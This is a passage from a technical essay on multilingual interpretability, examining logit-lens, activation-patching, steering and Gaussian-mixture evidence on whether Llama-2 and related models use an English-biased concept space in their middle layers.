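Making the English token more likely than the Chinese one requires even less alignment than giving it a high probability. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, because the other tokens cancel out. This difference is the inner product of the state with the unembedding contrast, the row for "flower" minus the row for 花. Odds of 10 to 1 require a difference of about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10.

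If the two rows are unrelated, the contrast has a length of 1.52 × √2, or 2.15, and random directions produce differences with a standard deviation of 2.15. A difference of 2.3, which gives "flower" ten-to-one odds over 花, is only about one standard deviation, so roughly one random direction in seven would favour "flower" at least that strongly. At a difference of 2.3, the state has a cosine of 0.012 with the contrast, and its component along the contrast contains 0.014% of its squared length. The rows of a word and its translation may resemble each other, which would shorten the contrast and make such odds somewhat rarer. With a cosine of 0.3 between the rows, about one random direction in ten would still favour "flower" by ten to one or more.

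The odds on one prompt therefore provide almost no evidence. The English result is convincing because English leads on average across 139 words, several tasks and three model sizes. If an independent coin toss decided which language led for each word, such a consistent lead would almost never occur.

But the preferences need not be independent. One component shared by all the middle-layer states could raise every English token a little and tilt all 139 pairs the same way. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) reports something like this in translation from English into Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian. It uses the logit lens to add up the probability of words like "the" and "of", which occur only in English and have nothing to do with the concept being translated. Their total rises from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then falls to 0.03 by layer 33. Because these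 prompts start from English, the figure may overstate the tendency for prompts like those of Wendler and colleagues, whose main tests contain no English.

But a general tilt toward English can't explain the whole result, because "flower" is also much more probable than thousands of other English tokens. Its absolute probability is therefore good evidence that the state encodes something specific to the concept. Its lead over Chinese could come from the concept, the general tilt or both. Wendler and colleagues infer from their two-dimensional map that a state gives high probability to a whole language in addition to the right word.

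One could separate these contributions by measuring the logit difference between "flower" and 花 on prompts about other words, then subtracting it from the difference on the flower prompt. The subtraction would remove any general preference for one token over the other and leave the preference specific to the concept. The published curves don't separate them.

*The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, warns that logit-lens probabilities can be poorly calibrated, since the unembedding matrix is never trained to decode middle-layer states. A probability of 0.9 for "flower" in layer 50 doesn't mean that the model would be right 90% of the time if it stopped there. The argument above doesn't depend on the lens being calibrated.

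### Two senses of unembedding alignment

A state can align with the output vectors in two ways. In selective alignment, it scores higher for particular tokens than for the rest of the vocabulary, which is what the logit lens measures. In bulk alignment, a large share of its length lies in the directions that the output vectors use heavily. Token energy measures bulk alignment relative to a typical output vector.

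Neither implies the other. To see this, take a vocabulary simpler than Llama-2's but with the same lengths. Its 32,000 rows fill 4,096 dimensions evenly and have nothing in the other 4,096, so E² is exactly the share of a state's squared length inside the first half of the space. Now compare two states:

- State A has 1% of its squared length along the row for "flower" and the other 99% outside the rows' dimensions.
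- State B lies entirely inside the rows' dimensions, in a direction unrelated to any particular token.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Token energy E | 10% | 100% |
| Highest logit | 13.8 | about 9 |
| Highest probability | 97% | about 2% |
| Entropy | 0.7 bits | 11.6 bits |

State B has ten times the token energy of state A, but its distribution is as uncertain as an even choice among about 3,000 tokens. Its energy is spread across moderate positive and negative scores for a great many tokens, so no token scores far above the rest. State A has very little token energy, but all of it comes from one token. State A is an extreme version of the states in layers 41 to 70.

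Real models have directions that move many logits at once without selecting an answer. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied neurons, the units inside a layer that each add a fixed vector to the residual stream in varying amounts. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, it found some neurons that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. This shifts the output towards or away from the token frequency distribution, which the model tends to approach when it is uncertain. A state that lay mostly along such a direction could have high token energy while predicting little beyond which tokens are common.

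A middle-layer state that decodes to "flower" is therefore evidence of selective alignment with an English token. It doesn't show that the whole state has the geometry of the output layer, since 99% of its squared length can lie elsewhere. The logit lens shows which token scores highest at each layer. Whether the model reasons with what that token represents depends on what later layers do with the state. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) therefore goes further than the measurement allows when it describes the middle layers of Llama-2 as an abstract, English-centred concept space and concludes that the logit-lens result "confirms" English as an internal pivot for reasoning. Bayazit and colleagues make a similar distinction, noting that a state can lie closest to one language's cluster of hidden states and still decode as another language.

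Low token energy doesn't show that the concept lies outside the vocabulary's directions, because E measures the whole state, and the part that encodes "flower" may be a small fraction of it. That part could align well with the output vectors while the rest, which may be unrelated to the concept, keeps E low.

How well a vector's top few tokens represent it also depends on the method of projection. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, tested this on GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. They projected pairs of random vectors onto the vocabulary, kept only the 1,000 largest entries of each projection, and checked whether these still reproduced the similarity between the vectors. When they projected both vectors by multiplying them by the embedding matrix, as the logit lens does, the agreement was 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect.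 When they projected one of them with the matrix's pseudo-inverse instead, it was 0.10. The top entries of the plain projection therefore preserve much of the vector, but the test kept 1,000 tokens, while the English result usually depends on one word and its fragments.

### What the logit lens cannot see

The logit lens cannot distinguish between two states that differ only in directions orthogonal to every unembedding row. We can show this with the earlier toy vocabulary by adding a third coordinate to the states and setting it to zero in each row: (1, 2, 0) for "flower", (3, 1, 0) for 花 and (−2, 1, 0) for "stone". The states (1, 7, 5) and (1, 7, −5) both have a root mean square of 5, so they normalize to (0.2, 1.4, 1) and (0.2, 1.4, −1). Both give logits of 3, 2 and 1, so the lens decodes each as "flower" with a probability of 67%.

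Suppose the next layer adds (6, −6, 0) when the third coordinate is positive and nothing when it is negative. The first state becomes (7, 1, 5) and decodes as 花 with 93% probability, while the second still decodes as "flower". The sign of the third coordinate therefore determines whether the final word is Chinese or English, even though this coordinate has no effect on the logits through the rows of U.

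A transformer can work this way because each layer computes its update from the whole hidden state, as the formulas in *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) show. Each layer has its own learned weights and can respond to directions in which the rows of U are small. The logit lens skips the remaining updates, so it omits everything these directions would have contributed through them. Wendler and colleagues acknowledge that such information enters their lens-based analysis only as noise. Their examples include information used for attention, which passes information between positions, and for intermediate calculations.

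Every direction in Llama-2 has some effect on the lens's output, but real models have some directions with almost none. Stolfo and colleagues decomposed GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix into 768 perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly they affect the logits. The effect drops to almost zero around the 755th. They also found neurons in the last layer of Llama-2-7B that write mostly to the weakest 1% of directions.

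Even these directions affect the output, through the final normalization. Adding length in a direction that the rows barely use increases the state's root mean square, and dividing by it shrinks all the logits by the same factor. If this doubles the length of a state that gives "flower" 90%, every logit halves. By the arithmetic used for Llama-2-70B above, the probability of "flower" falls to about 2%, but its rank stays the same. Stolfo and colleagues found that these neurons change the output's entropy considerably but rarely change which token comes first.

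Because the logit lens includes the normalization, its output depends on the length of the unseen component but not on its orientation within the unseen directions. A confident readout limits that length, since "flower" must hold about 1% of the squared length to reach 90% probability. The remaining 99% could contain the target language, the context of the sentence or nothing useful to later layers, and the output would be nearly the same in each case.

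The opposite error is possible in the early layers, where the lens produces no word. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) cautions that features in intermediate layers may lie in different subspaces from the final outputs, which makes direct decoding unreliable. The state could therefore already encode the concept of a flower in the first 40 layers, despite their high entropy.

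## The concept-space explanation and its tests by activation patching

Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers of Llama-2 work with concepts, which would explain both the English words and the low token energy. In their account, a middle-layer state that encodes the idea of a flower lies a little nearer to "flower" than to 花, and also holds much information that is irrelevant to the next word. Later experiments support part of this explanation. In several models, a word's meaning and the language of the answer are separate enough that researchers can change either one without changing the other. Those experiments don't test whether the meaning lies in directions away from the unembedding rows.

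### Three phases on a sphere

The explanation divides the model's work on a prompt into three phases. For the 70-billion-parameter model, they are as follows:

- In layers 1–40, the model builds up features of the current token, for instance by joining fragments into words and words into larger units. None of this concerns the next token yet, so the states stay nearly at right angles to the output vectors, the logits are small and entropy is high.
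- In layers 41–70, the states lie in a "concept space". A concept's vector is nearer to the tokens that can express it, in any language, than to other tokens, so entropy drops. English tokens are nearest because the model saw so much English in training. The states also carry context and the target language, which keeps their token energy low.
- In layers 71–80, the model turns the concept into a word of the target language and discards whatever the prediction doesn't need, so token energy rises.

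Wendler and colleagues illustrate this with a sketch that shrinks the 8,192 dimensions to three. States and tokens lie on a sphere around the origin, and each axis has a meaning:

- The x-axis, from left to right, is language. English words are on the left and Chinese words on the right.
- The y-axis, from back to front, is the concept. The sketch has only one, sweetness.
- The z-axis, from bottom to top, is spare room for context, the target language and anything else the model needs to store.

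All tokens lie on the equator, so they have no z component. A state starts at the north pole, at right angles to every token. The middle layers rotate it towards the front, where the words for "sweet" are. The English word has a larger y component than the Chinese one, so it gets the higher score. The last layers then rotate the state along the equator to the Chinese side.

The sketch has no coordinates, but adding some lets us calculate its predictions. For example, "sweet" could be at (−0.8, 0.6, 0) and its Chinese translation, 甜, at (0.96, 0.28, 0). "Bitter" and its translation would have the same coordinates with the sign of y reversed, and each logit would be 10 times the cosine.

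| Position of the state | Probability of "sweet" | Probability of 甜 | Token energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| North pole: (0, 0, 1) | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Part of the way to the front: (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 87% | 13% | 35% |
| Front of the equator: (0, 1, 0) | 96% | 4% | 58% |
| On the Chinese word: (0.96, 0.28, 0) | 0% | 83% | 106% |

The probabilities follow the observed order, with no clear answer at first, then English, then Chinese. Token energy, however, rises at every step.

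### The energy curve does not fit the first step

In the real model, token energy is about 20% in both the early and the middle layers. Wendler and colleagues write that the concept space, unlike the states of the first phase, is no longer orthogonal to the output vectors. But by their own measure, the states of both phases are about equally close to the vocabulary, and the phases differ in entropy instead.

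The state may still turn towards "flower" around layer 40, since a turn large enough for a confident prediction barely raises token energy. But that turn brings the state closer to "flower" and closely related tokens without bringing it noticeably closer to the vocabulary as a whole, whereas the move away from the north pole in the sketch does.

The last phase fits the sketch better, though only in the direction of the change. Token energy rises when the decoded word changes to Chinese, but it reaches only 30%, whereas the sketch implies about 100%. If the last layers discard what the prediction doesn't need, they leave most of it in place. They may instead discard nothing and add a component along the output vectors, which would also raise token energy because normalization would then shrink everything else in proportion.

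A weaker version of the explanation is still consistent with the evidence. In this version, the middle layers favour tokens that fit the concept, the last layers favour tokens that also fit the language, and most of the hidden state has some other role throughout.

### What the claim says, and three ways to read it

The original claim by Wendler and colleagues is that the concept space is "partially orthogonal" to a token space that the model reaches only in the final layers, and that English is a pivot in a semantic sense "rather than a purely lexical" one. They reject the idea that the model first translates into English and then starts again from the English word. They acknowledge that they know little about the structure of the concept space in its original dimensions.

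"Partially orthogonal" is hard to test because it has no defined threshold for what counts as partial. Since the rows of U span the whole space, the phrase can only mean that part of a middle-layer state lies in directions that the rows use little. We can't tell whether that part is larger than it would be for a random direction without knowing the chance level of token energy for Llama-2.

The English readout itself is compatible with at least three accounts of the middle layers:

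- Translation through English words. The model works out the word "flower", and the late layers translate it into 花.
- An English-biased concept space, which is the original proposal. The model has no English word in the middle layers, but the vector for the concept itself leans towards English tokens.
- A shared space with a small English component. The vector for the concept favours no language. A separate component, perhaps the same for all concepts, raises English tokens, and the logit lens picks up the combination.

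All three could produce the same curves of English followed by Chinese. Low token energy doesn't distinguish them either, because a confident readout takes so little of a state's length that a model translating through English words in its middle layers could still have a token energy of 20%.

The accounts differ in what should happen if someone removed the English part of the state. Under the first, the model would lose the word it was about to translate. Under the second, the removal would damage the concept, because its bias towards English is part of how the model encodes it. Under the third, the model should still produce the Chinese answer.

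### Copying a state from one prompt into another

Activation patching can test parts of the concept-space explanation. A researcher runs a model on two prompts, copies a hidden state from the first run into the second, and observes how the second run's answer changes. Unlike the logit lens, which only decodes a hidden state, patching shows what later layers do with it.

Patching experiments that copy, average or add whole hidden states also can't show whether a concept lies near the output vectors (the rows of U) or far from them. A copy of Llama-2 could be built to apply a fixed rotation to every hidden state after layer 20 and reverse it before layer 21. This copy would give exactly the same answers as the original. It would also give the same results when a researcher copies the rotated states between prompts, averages them or adds the difference between two of them, because all these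 vectors rotate together. The cosines between states would stay the same too, but the angles between the states and the rows of U would change.

Activation patching tests can show whether a concept is separable from the output language. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested this on Llama-2-7B. For example, they paired a prompt for translating the German word for "book" into Italian with a prompt for translating the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. Both prompts begin with five solved examples. For one layer at a time, they copied the state after that layer at the last position of the first prompt into the same place in the second. The results below are averages over 200 pairs of prompts, with layers numbered from 0 to 31.

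| Layer at which the state is copied | Answer to the second prompt | Concept | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 | lemon | Chinese |
| 12–16 | limone | lemon | Italian |
| 17–31 | libro | book | Italian |

The middle row is surprising because the model answers "limone" even though the second prompt contains no Italian and the first doesn't mention a lemon. By layer 12, the copied state already contains the instruction to answer in Italian but not the concept of a book. The later layers then get the concept of a lemon from earlier positions in the second prompt, which contain the French word for "lemon". The output language and the concept reach the last position at different layers, and the model can combine a language from one prompt with a concept from another.

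The first row also helps explain the early layers, where the logit lens decodes nothing. Before about layer 12, even copying in a state from a prompt of random words in random languages does no harm, provided that the prompt has the same layout. Dumas and colleagues conclude that the last position, a quotation mark, at first only marks where the answer belongs. So at this position in the smallest model, the lens is probably not failing to detect a concept that is already there.

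In the third row, the state is copied from the layers just after the middle of Llama-2-7B, where the lens favours English. It makes the model write "libro" although the surrounding prompt specifies Chinese, so the instruction to use Italian must have come with the state. If the lens results for other languages carry over to Italian, the same state would decode as "book". An English readout can evidently coexist with an instruction to answer in another language. This rules out the crudest version of translation through English, in which the state is only an English word.

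### Averaging a concept over languages

So far, the model could still have a separate concept for each input language. It might encode a German version of "book" and then use a procedure specific to German and Italian. Dumas and colleagues tested this by averaging. Suppose that the state for a word is the sum of a concept part and a language part:

state("Buch") = concept(BOOK) + language(German)

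If the model represents concept and language separately, averaging activations over several languages keeps the concept and blends only the language parts. If the two were inseparable, the average would be an incoherent mixture, and a procedure specific to one pair of languages should fail on it.

They took states from the last token of the word to be translated, because a state from the end of the prompt would also carry that prompt's output language. They averaged the states from five prompts, which had German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as input languages and five different output languages. The average then replaced the state at the French word for "lemon" in one layer and all later layers. When the replacement began at any layer up to 15, the model gave the Chinese word for "book" with high probability, higher than with a state from a single language.

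As a control, averaging over five prompts with the same language pair but different examples brought no improvement, so the gain comes from the variety of languages and not just from averaging away noise in the examples. Averaging over languages also helped in Llama-2-70B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B. Llama-2-7B also wrote definitions from the averaged states, and a separate program that compares meanings rated them about as close to the dictionary's as definitions written from the word itself, or slightly closer.

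This is good evidence that the models share concepts across input languages, at least for the simple, easily pictured nouns in the test. Dumas and colleagues did not study words like the German "Waldeinsamkeit" (the feeling of being alone in the woods), which have no equivalent in most languages.

But the two hypotheses leave out translation through English. If the model converted "Buch", "libro" and "книга" into an English-based representation of "book", averaging these states would give the same representation, and the experiment would have the same result. The five input languages did not include English, but this doesn't show whether the model translates through it. The experiment rules out a separate code for each input language, but not a shared, English-like code.

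Two kinds of orthogonality are also easy to confuse. As an example of how concept and language could vary independently, Dumas and colleagues describe a space that splits into two orthogonal parts, one for the concept and one for the language. Wendler and colleagues instead propose that concepts are partly orthogonal to output vectors. A model could have either property without the other. The averaging test doesn't depend on either, since the parts of the sum above can be at any angle to each other.

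### Shared meaning with and without a readable language

If models share concepts across languages, translations should also have similar hidden states in ordinary text. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models place inputs with similar meanings near one another whatever their form, as a theory in neuroscience holds for the human brain. The paper compares the hidden states for 5,260 English sentences with those for their Chinese translations in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In the middle layers, the cosine similarity between translations reached more than 0.8. Hidden states in a model often resemble one another anyway, so the more useful result is that translations were clearly more similar than unrelated sentences, and only in the middle layers.

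The four models differ in their main training language, which helps to separate the question of whether languages share representations from the question of whether those representations are English. Llama-2 and Llama-3 were trained mostly on English, and the logit lens decodes their middle layers as English even when the input is Chinese. Baichuan-2 was trained mostly on Chinese, and its middle layers decode as Chinese even when the input is English. The decoded language therefore follows the training data. BLOOM was trained on a more balanced mixture and shows no dominant language in its middle layers, but translations of the same text still have similar hidden states there.

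BLOOM is weaker evidence for the third reading than it seems. It appears to have a shared space without a pivot language, but the logit lens works poorly on BLOOM, often returning the input token, and when Wu and colleagues inspected the nearest tokens, they mostly found symbols with no clear meaning. A pivot language could be present in a form that the lens can't decode.

Their results on program code are harder to reconcile with the idea that the model translates through English words. When Llama-2 is about to write an argument in a Python function call, its early and middle layers are usually closer to the argument's name in the function's definition than to the expression that actually comes next. For a function defined as range(start, end, step), the lens may favour "end" where the program continues with a particular number or variable. The word "end" describes the argument's role but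 doesn't determine its value, so later layers must get the right expression from the rest of the state or from the context. The test covered 540 arguments from one collection of short programs, in a single model.

Wu and colleagues also report that using English to change these shared states has predictable effects on a model's output when the input is in another form. This makes it less likely that the sharing is a mere by-product of training. Their results support shared meaning, but similarity between states gives no information about where the concepts lie relative to the output vectors, and the lens results show only that some English rows score higher than their competitors.

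### Why English vectors might steer better

Steering changes a state by adding a vector to it. To make a model write about animals, a researcher takes the average state for sentences about animals, subtracts the average for other sentences, and adds the difference to the model's states as it generates text. If concepts are entirely neutral between languages, the language of the sentences shouldn't matter.

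In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) found that vectors from English sentences generally worked best, even when the prompt and the output were in another language. English vectors also worked at a wider range of layers. The study used 72 words, each with ten sentences and ten open-ended prompts in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and tested four models: Llama-3.1-70B, Gemma-2-27B, Aya-23-35B and Mixtral-8x22B. A trial counted as a success if the generated text contained the intended word and did not collapse into stuttering.

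An English vector can put the right Dutch word into a Dutch sentence, which is further evidence that concepts are separable from the output language. Schut and colleagues go further and conclude that the concept space isn't universal and that models choose content words in a space close to English. They present this as a challenge to Wendler and colleagues and to Dumas and colleagues. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since the original paper also proposed an English-biased concept space.

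A simpler possible explanation for the advantage of English is that these models have learned far more about it, so English sentences may give a cleaner estimate of a language-neutral concept. Vectors for the same topic in different languages have a cosine of about 0.8. If an English vector had a cosine of 0.95 with the shared concept, a Dutch vector had 0.84, and their remaining components were orthogonal, the cosine between the two vectors would be 0.95 × 0.84, or about 0.8. The English vector would then steer better even though the concept was language-neutral. The improvement from averaging over languages in the patching experiments fits this explanation well. One could test it by comparing the average of the Dutch, French, German and Mandarin vectors with the English vector.

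Schut and colleagues also blended the hidden states for the same fact in two languages, such as "the capital of Canada" in English and Dutch. Accuracy stayed between the levels for each language alone, and the answers were most often in English. The steady accuracy would make sense if the languages share a representation of the fact. The test is fairly lenient, though, because many capitals, including Ottawa, have the same name in several languages.

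In their logit-lens results, English equivalents appeared for 41% of the generated Mandarin words in Aya-23 and 71% in Gemma-2, mostly for nouns and verbs. In Llama-3.1 and Aya-23, words like "and" or "the" rarely appeared in English first. This bears on the third reading, because a component that raised all English tokens equally should have raised these words too. Either the English component is tied to words with a meaning of their own, or it is strong only at certain points in a sentence.

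None of these tests measures an angle with an unembedding row. The success rates would be the same whether the steering vectors lay almost entirely along directions that the vocabulary uses heavily or almost entirely outside them.

### An English signal that arrives before the content

If the English component is separate from the concept, it should be transferable alone. *Language Defaults Before Content* comes closest to doing this. It starts with sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another, such as well from Hindi into English and badly from Kashmiri into Chinese. It copies the state at the last position of the successful run into the failing one, one layer at a time. It also adds three important controls: a state from a run on a different sentence, the average state of all successful runs, and the average difference between successful and failing runs,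 which is added to the existing state instead of replacing it.

In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, copying states from runs that translate into English has almost no effect before layer 15. Copying the state at layer 15 raises the output's similarity to the correct English translation by 8.0 points on a 100-point scale, and at layer 16 by 28.5 points. Copying a state from the wrong sentence has almost the same effect, with gains of 7.8 and 28.5 points, so at this depth the state switches the output to English without transferring the sentence's content. Adding the average difference, which is the same for every sentence, gives gains of 6.7 and 29.4 points, so one fixed direction is enough to switch the output to English.

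One layer later, the sentence's content begins to affect the output. This shows most clearly on a four-choice reading test. When the copied state comes from a run on the same question in a language the model handles well, accuracy rises from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. With a state from another question, accuracy levels off at about 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B show the same order, with English at layers 18 and 13 respectively and content one layer later, although the two steps overlap somewhat in Llama.

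The signal for most other target languages appears much later, at layers 22 to 24 in Gemma, and copying the state there changes the output language in fewer than half of the cases. The logit lens shows a similar delay in translation from English into Russian, where Cyrillic tokens have a combined probability of 10% or less up to layer 23 and 97% by layer 33. *Language Defaults Before Content* therefore interprets the early signal as a default to English and other well-resourced languages in Latin script, which the model later replaces if the task requires it.

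"Default" may be too strong a word for the patching result. Copying a state from one run to another at layer 16 changes the language, which would not happen if every run had the same English default there. Runs with English as their target must therefore already differ from the others at this depth. Patching shows that a request for English takes effect earlier than a request for Chinese or Russian. The evidence for an English default in runs with other targets comes from logit-lens readings, in which English function words rose and then faded during translation from English into Nynorsk.

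Even so, a fixed English direction that works for any sentence fits well with a shared space that has a separate English component. It fits less well with the idea that each concept has its own lean towards English, though a model could have both. The direction also comes from prompts that ask for English, so it may not be the one that makes "flower" appear in the middle layers before the model outputs 花. The study separates content from language in both directions but, like the others, does not establish how much of the content lies along the rows of U.

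This order seems to contradict the experiment with books and lemons, in which patching transferred the output language before the concept. But Dumas and colleagues transferred Italian, a well-resourced language in Latin script, and the early signal in Gemma is specific to such languages. Reversing their experiment by patching a state from a prompt with a Chinese answer into one with an Italian answer would show whether the language still comes first.

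## How the English result changes with the probe and the model

An English readout might occur because the hidden state is closer to English than to the model's other languages, or because the unembedding matrix's rows for English words score well on almost any middle-layer state. Bayazit and colleagues assigned languages to the same hidden states in three ways, one of which doesn't use the unembedding matrix, and the results often differed. English was most prominent with the raw logit lens, but in some models it appeared even with the method that doesn't use the matrix.

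### Three ways to assign a language to a state

The raw logit lens and the tuned lens both decode a state into text, but the tuned lens first applies a learned affine map. Ordinary text has no known answer, such as "flower," to look for, so with either lens Bayazit and colleagues generate a short continuation from the states at one layer and pass it to GlotLID, a program that identifies languages. They restrict GlotLID's scores to a list of candidate languages and rescale them to add up to 1.

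The remaining method, a Gaussian mixture, uses only the positions of the hidden states, not the vocabulary. At each layer, the team collects states from up to 100 prompts in each language and keeps the principal components that account for 98% of the variance. It then fits a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with a centre and a spread along each component, to each language's states. The probability that a new state belongs to a language is the density of that language's Gaussian at the state, divided by the sum of the densities for all the languages.

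The mixture can assign a state to Chinese even when the logit lens decodes it as an English word. The toy state (1, 7, 5), for example, decodes as "flower". Suppose that in the third coordinate, where the rows of U are zero, states from Chinese text are centred on 5 and states from English text on −5, both with a standard deviation of 4, and that the two clouds are otherwise identical. At this state, the Chinese cloud is about 23 times as dense as the English one, so the mixture assigns the state to Chinese with a probability of 96%. Both results are correct, because the state lies among the Chinese states but scores highest for an English word.

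Bayazit and colleagues tested up to 12 models, most with 7 to 9 billion parameters, in up to 27 languages. Their controlled prompts follow the original study's copying, cloze and translation tasks, and include 16,146 translation prompts in nine languages. They scored these prompts with the original measure, the probability of starting the right word. They compared all three methods on open-ended material, made up of ordinary sentences and 882 non-English questions in ten languages from INCLUDE, a multilingual test of regional knowledge. They examined the states halfway through each prompt, averaging over five positions.

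### Llama-2, Aya-23 and Apertus

The raw logit lens gave English much more probability on the INCLUDE questions than on the controlled tasks. The tuned lens moved probability from English to the question's language. The mixture also favoured the question's language over English, most clearly in the third quarter of the layers. The gap between the raw lens and the mixture was widest for models with moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama-3.1-8B. There, the raw lens still produced a lot of English at depths where the mixture already favoured the question's language.

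Three models show how much the pattern varies. Aya-23 supports 23 languages, and Apertus is a newer open model with stronger multilingual results.

| | Llama-2-7B | Aya-23-8B | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on INCLUDE | 27.7% | 40.1% | 53.1% |
| Raw lens, translation between other languages | English often keeps a fairly high probability | English is a weaker competitor | English is weaker still, and the target language rises earlier |
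| Mixture's confidence in its top language | drops near the start, recovers in the middle to late layers | drops near the start, recovers in the middle to late layers | low until the late layers |
| Languages the mixture chooses when it doesn't choose the question's own | English and others | a temporary surge of English | almost never English |

Bayazit and colleagues use "earlier mixing" to mean this drop in confidence. After the first few layers of Llama-2 and Aya-23, a state no longer belongs clearly to one language's cloud, but the language of the decoded text generally changes much later. In OLMo-2, however, which was trained mostly on English, states belong clearly to one language's cloud at nearly every layer.

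The surge of English in Aya-23 matters because the mixture never uses the unembedding matrix. At the layers where it occurs, hidden states from questions in other languages lie closer to the cloud of English states than to the cloud for their own language. An English signal can therefore be present in the hidden states themselves, but this doesn't show that the same property of the states causes the English readout.

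*What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* finds Japanese words as well as English ones in the decoded output of layers 20 to 27 when Aya-23 translates from English into Chinese. English still has the highest probability in those layers, but this is less surprising than in Wendler and colleagues' experiments because English is the source language here.

### Agreement stays low during training

In Apertus's late layers, raw decoding and the mixture both give English a low average probability and the question's language a high one. The methods are less alike than these averages make them look, because the mixture sometimes gives a third language more probability than the question's language.

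Bayazit and colleagues therefore counted how often the methods chose the same language for the same prompt and layer. They did this at ten stages in the training of OLMo-2-7B and Apertus-8B, from 210 billion to about 4 trillion tokens. Agreement between decoding and the mixture was low at every stage for both models, especially Apertus.

The two methods' results also changed at different times in OLMo-2. The clouds were already well separated at the earliest stage, while the decoded language became consistent only over the first 20 to 30% of training. In Apertus, both methods' results changed sharply between 20 and 40% of training, after which each method gave the language it ranked highest a probability of about 0.9 in the late layers. The methods can evidently disagree even when both give high probabilities. Instruction tuning had little effect, even though it often uses less multilingual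 text.

### What could explain the disagreement

Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because it may remove a real English stage. Bayazit and colleagues' results fit this concern. They trained the lens on equal amounts of text in 27 languages, so English was the right output for only about one text in 27. A fixed offset that lowered the scores of all English tokens would have improved the predictions for most of the non-English texts. The lens could therefore remove a general lean towards English without learning to translate any particular word.

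But training would reward the same offset even if the lean toward English were only a fault of the raw lens. The disappearance of English under the tuned lens therefore doesn't show whether the English stage is real or a bias in the readout.

Rescaling the raw lens's probabilities to the candidate languages also hides how weak the evidence is. If the English word has a probability of 0.2% and the target word 0.05%, rescaling gives English 80%, although the two words together have a probability of only 0.25%. In open-ended text, GlotLID has to assign a language even to fragments, and Bayazit and colleagues found some models' raw output hard to interpret. Part of the extra English could come from this forced labeling.

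The mixture has a different bias, because it learns each cloud from text in that language. Halfway through a French question, every recent token is French, so the states should resemble those from other French text. The mixture may mainly detect the language of the input, while the lens decodes possible next tokens. The mixture could also be using the script or the way the tokenizer splits words. Results were similar for science, social science and the humanities, which makes subject an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out script, since a language's script is the same in every subject.

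The comparison of all three methods didn't include translation prompts, which would separate the input language from the output language. In every prompt, the input and expected continuation were in the same language, so the results don't show whether a state in a French-to-Chinese translation would lie nearest the French, Chinese or English cloud.

The mixture's confidence is also hard to compare with the lens's. The mixture treats the principal components as independent within each language and multiplies their densities. If each of 100 components favours French by a factor of only 1.1, the combined odds are about 14,000 to 1. If the components are correlated, the mixture counts much of the same evidence repeatedly. OLMo-2's consistently high confidence therefore doesn't necessarily mean its clouds are far apart.

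### When the mixture discards the language

In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) found that keeping 98% of the variance can remove almost everything the mixture needs. They applied the same threshold to 21 models before fitting a mixture. In all the Qwen3 models, SmolLM3 and the BLOOM models above a billion parameters, two directions accounted for 98% of the variance at the layers where languages seemed most mixed. The hidden states of these models have between 1,024 and 5,120 dimensions.

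Holmström and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize which of ten languages a state came from. Accuracy fell to chance in the two retained directions but was 96 to 99% in the discarded ones. The reduction discarded the directions that distinguished the languages because the states varied too little along them. The clouds therefore overlap and the languages appear to mix, although the languages are still almost perfectly separable in the full states.

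A probe can also understate how much a model shares between languages. In XGLM-4.5B, the dimensionality reduction kept about 1,700 directions, and only 3% of tokens fitted another language's cloud better than their own, which suggests almost no sharing. The figure for BLOOM-7.1B was 79%. But when Holmström and colleagues looked at each state's nearest neighbours in the full space, languages were at least as intermingled in XGLM-4.5B as in BLOOM-7.1B.

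Bayazit and colleagues studied none of these 21 models, so it is uncertain whether the same collapse affects their results. The collapse would produce low confidence like Apertus's before the late layers, but so would genuine mixing. OLMo-2 seems unaffected, since its clouds remain distinct. Reporting the number of retained components at each layer would help settle the question, as would refitting the mixture on the discarded directions.

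Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for deciding between the methods, because a model's internal language can only be inferred. The raw lens probably overstates how English the states are overall, since states that it decodes as English often lie closer to those of another language. But the signal is unlikely to be only an artifact of the unembedding matrix, given the English surge in Aya-23 and the patching experiments in which a copied state switches the output to English.

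### Models trained mainly on other languages

If English dominates because of the training data, changing the mix of languages should change the readout. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, tested this by applying the raw logit lens to Llama-2 and eight models specialized in Japanese, Chinese, French or Arabic. Developers made four of the eight by further training English-centred models in the target language, and trained the other four from scratch on a more balanced mix of languages.

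| Model | Language | Training | English share | Own-language share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swallow-13B | Japanese | added to Llama-2 | 10% | 90% |
| ChineseLLaMA2-13B | Chinese | added to Llama-2 | 0% | 100% |
| Claire-Mistral-7B | French | added to Mistral | 0% | 100% |
| SambaLingo-7B | Arabic | added to Llama-2 | 25% | 75% |
| LLM-jp-3-13B | Japanese | from scratch | 45.8% | 48.6% |
| Baichuan2-13B | Chinese | from scratch | undisclosed | undisclosed |
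| Lucie-7B | French | from scratch | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| Jais-6.7B | Arabic | from scratch | 59.0% | 29.4% |

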